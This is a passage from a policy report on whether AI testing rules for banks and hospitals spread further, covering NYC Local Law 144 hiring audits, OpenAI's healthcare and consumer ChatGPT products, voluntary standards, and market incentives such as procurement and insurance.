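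Finally, a shift requires weaker rules for the firms that take over the business. For mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the new AI requirements apply to both banks and non-banks, which removes part of the difference in rules. The requirements do not cover personal loans, car loans or credit cards, so a shift caused by model checks is more likely there. If a lender rents a general-purpose model, however, moving the loan decision from a bank to a non-bank would change only who checks that use, because the developer would have done the same tests on the model either way.

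Researchers could test the claim better using the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. They could compare banks just above it with banks just below it, before and after April 2026, to see whether the larger ones lost more AI-based lending to non-banks. The guidance is less than eight months old, and the loan records for 2026 will not be available until next year.

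## Whether testing demands spread beyond regulated sectors

Strict rules for banks and hospitals could also help people those rules don't cover. Hospitals and the public use the same models, so if a hospital's tests reveal a fault and the developer fixes it, chatbots may improve for everyone. Such benefits could spread in at least four ways.

| Route | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
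| Shared model | A developer corrects a fault that hospitals found, and its free chatbot improves too | Scores for the free product before and after, and records linking the correction to hospitals |
| Contract terms | A developer writes a privacy term for hospitals, then extends it to all customers | The term appears in hospital contracts first and in public terms later |
| Common standards | A retailer adopts a standard that banks already follow | Counts of adopters in unregulated fields, and changes in how they test |
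| Copied laws | A city requires outside audits of hiring software | The audits take place, and someone corrects the faults they find |

For each route, it is hard to show that the change would not have happened anyway, because developers have commercial reasons to improve their models regardless of what hospitals ask for.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to extend compulsory AI audits to a new field, in this case hiring. American employers must obey anti-discrimination laws, but no authority approves hiring software before they use it. The city borrowed the outside audit from accounting and a statistic from federal employment guidelines.

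New York City bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

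The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

Suppose a tool advances 120 of 400 men and 75 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. The tool passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

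Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced 75 of 400 women, and the ratio falls to 0.63. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.46. There could therefore be a serious disparity against either sex despite the published ratio of 0.83.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for real audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the reports gave enough information to calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, that share fell to 28%.

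More than half of the audits (53%) found disparities, reporting at least one ratio below 0.8. But some were nearly worthless as tests. The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit can contain little or no information about its own hiring. Some auditors gave invented applicants randomly generated scores.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

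In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and of 26 that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might still be waiting for an auditor, might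 have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, or might have ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (Gerchick and colleagues' 53% is compatible with this, because their sample was larger and they counted an audit if any of its ratios was low.) In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a report can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad one could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth far more. A law that requires publication without setting a minimum ratio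 therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The change may have helped applicants in the city, but it didn't help anyone else.

### A law with few inspections

New York City relied heavily on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, although rejected applicants rarely know whether software influenced the decision. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls about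 hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department also underused the city's technology office, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department's staff had limited technical skills, and the office had agreed to help them judge which tools the law covered.

Regular inspection probably did more for testing in banks than the threat of a fine did in hiring. American guidance on checking models was never binding on banks, but examiners visited them and asked to see the records. Local Law 144, which covers hiring, is binding and carries daily fines, yet Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper.

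Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

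### What spread from New York

The law applies to employers, but most of them rent their hiring tools from software companies. Within a month of the law's start, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software companies that the law did not bind. Gerchick and colleagues also found that several employers' reports on tools from one supplier, HireVue, seemed to contain results from the same analysis. One city's demand on employers had evidently reached their suppliers, and an employer in Chicago could read those suppliers' audits too. This is fairly direct evidence that the publication of audits spread beyond the companies the law covers, but it does not show that any supplier made its software fairer.

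Other lawmakers have copied the law in a weaker form. Connecticut's SB5, which draws on laws such as New York's and takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require a bias audit. Employers still have some reason to test for bias, because courts may consider those tests when they judge a discrimination claim. Illinois instead banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, starting in January 2026. Illinois also requires notice, but as of June it had postponed the detailed rules.

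The method has spread a little further among researchers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a general process for outside assessors that draws partly on a framework for Local Law 144 audits. They then tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

### The hospital and public versions of ChatGPT

Suppliers of general-purpose models could spread protections much more widely than suppliers of hiring software. One such supplier, OpenAI, launched a health service for the public and a product for hospitals within two days of each other. The hospital product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, launched on 8 January 2026 and was already rolling out to AdventHealth and Memorial Sloan Kettering, according to AJMC (2026).

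| | ChatGPT for Healthcare | ChatGPT Health, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | No | Not for OpenAI's foundation models |
| Privacy | A contract under US health privacy law, a choice of where to store data, and encryption keys the hospital can control | Extra encryption, and separation from other chats |
| Logging | Audit logs for the organisation | The user's own chat history |
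| Access | Administrators set permissions by role | Users manage their own accounts |
| Final decision | A clinician | The user |

OpenAI promises both hospitals and the public that it won't train its models on their data. The promise may have started as a term in hospital contracts that OpenAI then extended to everyone, but the two products launched too close together for the timing to show this. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the promise to consumers, who might otherwise refuse to connect their medical records.

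The promise doesn't necessarily cover everything people tell ChatGPT about their health. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* reports that ChatGPT would suggest moving a health conversation into the Health section for its additional protections. OpenAI's later wording, in *Health in ChatGPT*, excludes connected medical records, Apple Health information and conversations that use them from training and targeted advertising. That wording would not cover someone who describes symptoms without connecting any records. Ordinary chats do have some protections, including encryption, temporary chats and deletion from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, which OpenAI says it built before launching the Health section.

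Under OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, the hospital's contract covers only "Eligible Services", such as ChatGPT Enterprise and a version of the programming interface that retains no data. The company's *HIPAA guide* makes the hospital responsible for managing access and securing staff devices. According to its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, the contract does not cover outside services that a user's coding tool connects to.

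Banks can buy many of the same controls as healthcare customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Healthcare and Regulated Workspace Functionality* lists role-based permissions and a connection for compliance teams among the features of regulated workspaces, but lists a clinical search tool only for the healthcare product. In these workspaces, the agreement covers web search only when it uses OpenAI's own index.

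Most of these protections would be hard to extend to the public because they depend on an institution. An audit log, for example, helps a hospital whose compliance staff read it, but a person using a chatbot on their own has no one to do that. OpenAI's health tests are an exception because they score the model's answers, which provides some evidence about both products. A hospital can also run trials on its own cases, which few members of the public could do.

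Some terms that regulated customers want could make safety harder to check. A developer that keeps no record of conversations protects patients' privacy, but it can't search those conversations later for a fault, the way Anthropic searched its test records. Large customers can also demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did.

### HealthBench and the free model

Users don't need compliance staff to benefit from an improvement in the model itself. If OpenAI trained its models using results from HealthBench, its set of health tests, everyone who used those models could benefit, whether or not they had paid for a hospital product.

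OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant brought "frontier health intelligence" to all free users, and that GPT-5.6 Sol performs even better on complex questions. It also says it is improving how its models ask for missing context and recognise when someone may need a professional. Asking for missing context could help a good deal, because users in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out important details.

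The claim is plausible, but OpenAI's statement does not separate the effect of HealthBench from general progress. A newer model usually reasons better about health because it reasons better about most things. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with health feedback and one without, on questions that neither had seen. They would also need to test the free product with real users.

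Even a clear improvement would not show that sector rules caused it. No medical regulator made OpenAI create HealthBench. A huge number of people were already asking ChatGPT health questions before the hospital product existed, which gave OpenAI ample reason to improve the answers. Hospitals may have benefited from work OpenAI did for the public, rather than the other way round.

### Voluntary standards

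Discussion of common standards focuses mostly on two documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it.

Evidence on how widely organisations use the NIST framework or ISO 42001 is mostly anecdotal. A company can say it follows the NIST framework without registering or passing a test, so nobody has a complete list of users. ISO 42001 certificates are easier to count, but they show that a company has a system for managing AI, not that a particular model is safe. The UK market study measured whether managers had heard of various methods, not whether they used them.

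Kim and colleagues describe the NIST framework, ISO 42001 and SR 11-7, the former American bank guidance, as tools that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. Their listing of a banking document beside two general ones shows that people outside banking have read it, but not that they pay for tests. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. Their own evidence is at an early stage, with trials on two systems and interviews with six experts.

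Researchers could check whether standards spread testing by following companies in retail or media before and after they adopt a standard. They could count the faults each company found and corrected, and compare the counts with those from similar companies that had not adopted the standard. A rise in certificates alone would be much weaker evidence, because a company might get certified to win a contract and change little else.

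### Buyers, insurers and investors

Buyers can also demand testing even where no law requires it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence could reward safer AI. They do not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

The argument rests on a formula in which a risky purchase is worth its expected value minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is the company's dislike of risk multiplied by the standard deviation of the possible results. Suppose a bank expects a tool to save it $1 million, with a standard deviation of $800,000, and its dislike of risk is 0.5. The tool is worth $1 million − 0.5 × $800,000, or $600,000. If a $50,000 test reduced the standard deviation to $500,000, the expected saving after paying for the test would be $950,000 and the penalty would be $250,000. The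 tool would then be worth $700,000, so the bank should buy the test.

The same formula explains why buyers may neglect risks to other people. If a hiring tool harms only rejected applicants, who never find out or sue, the employer's own results do not vary. The test would then reduce the tool's value to the employer by $50,000. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone puts a price on it, as a liability law could.

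The case studies come mostly from outside AI. For example, owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums in places prone to natural disasters. Insurers understand storm damage far better than language models, and they can insure buildings in many regions so that one storm does not hit them all. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one fault could lead all of them to file claims at once.

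Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have tried to keep up sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. Customers' worries can evidently change a supplier's terms. But an indemnity compensates the customer after something goes wrong, and a supplier can offer one without doing any more testing.

Procurement would help the public more if large buyers asked for changes to the model itself, or for test results that the developer had to publish. A hospital group could require a developer to measure how often its model agrees with a user's mistaken belief and publish the figure for every version. A start-up choosing a model for a wellbeing chatbot could then use the same figure. There is little evidence so far that hospitals or banks have won such terms from the companies that train frontier models.
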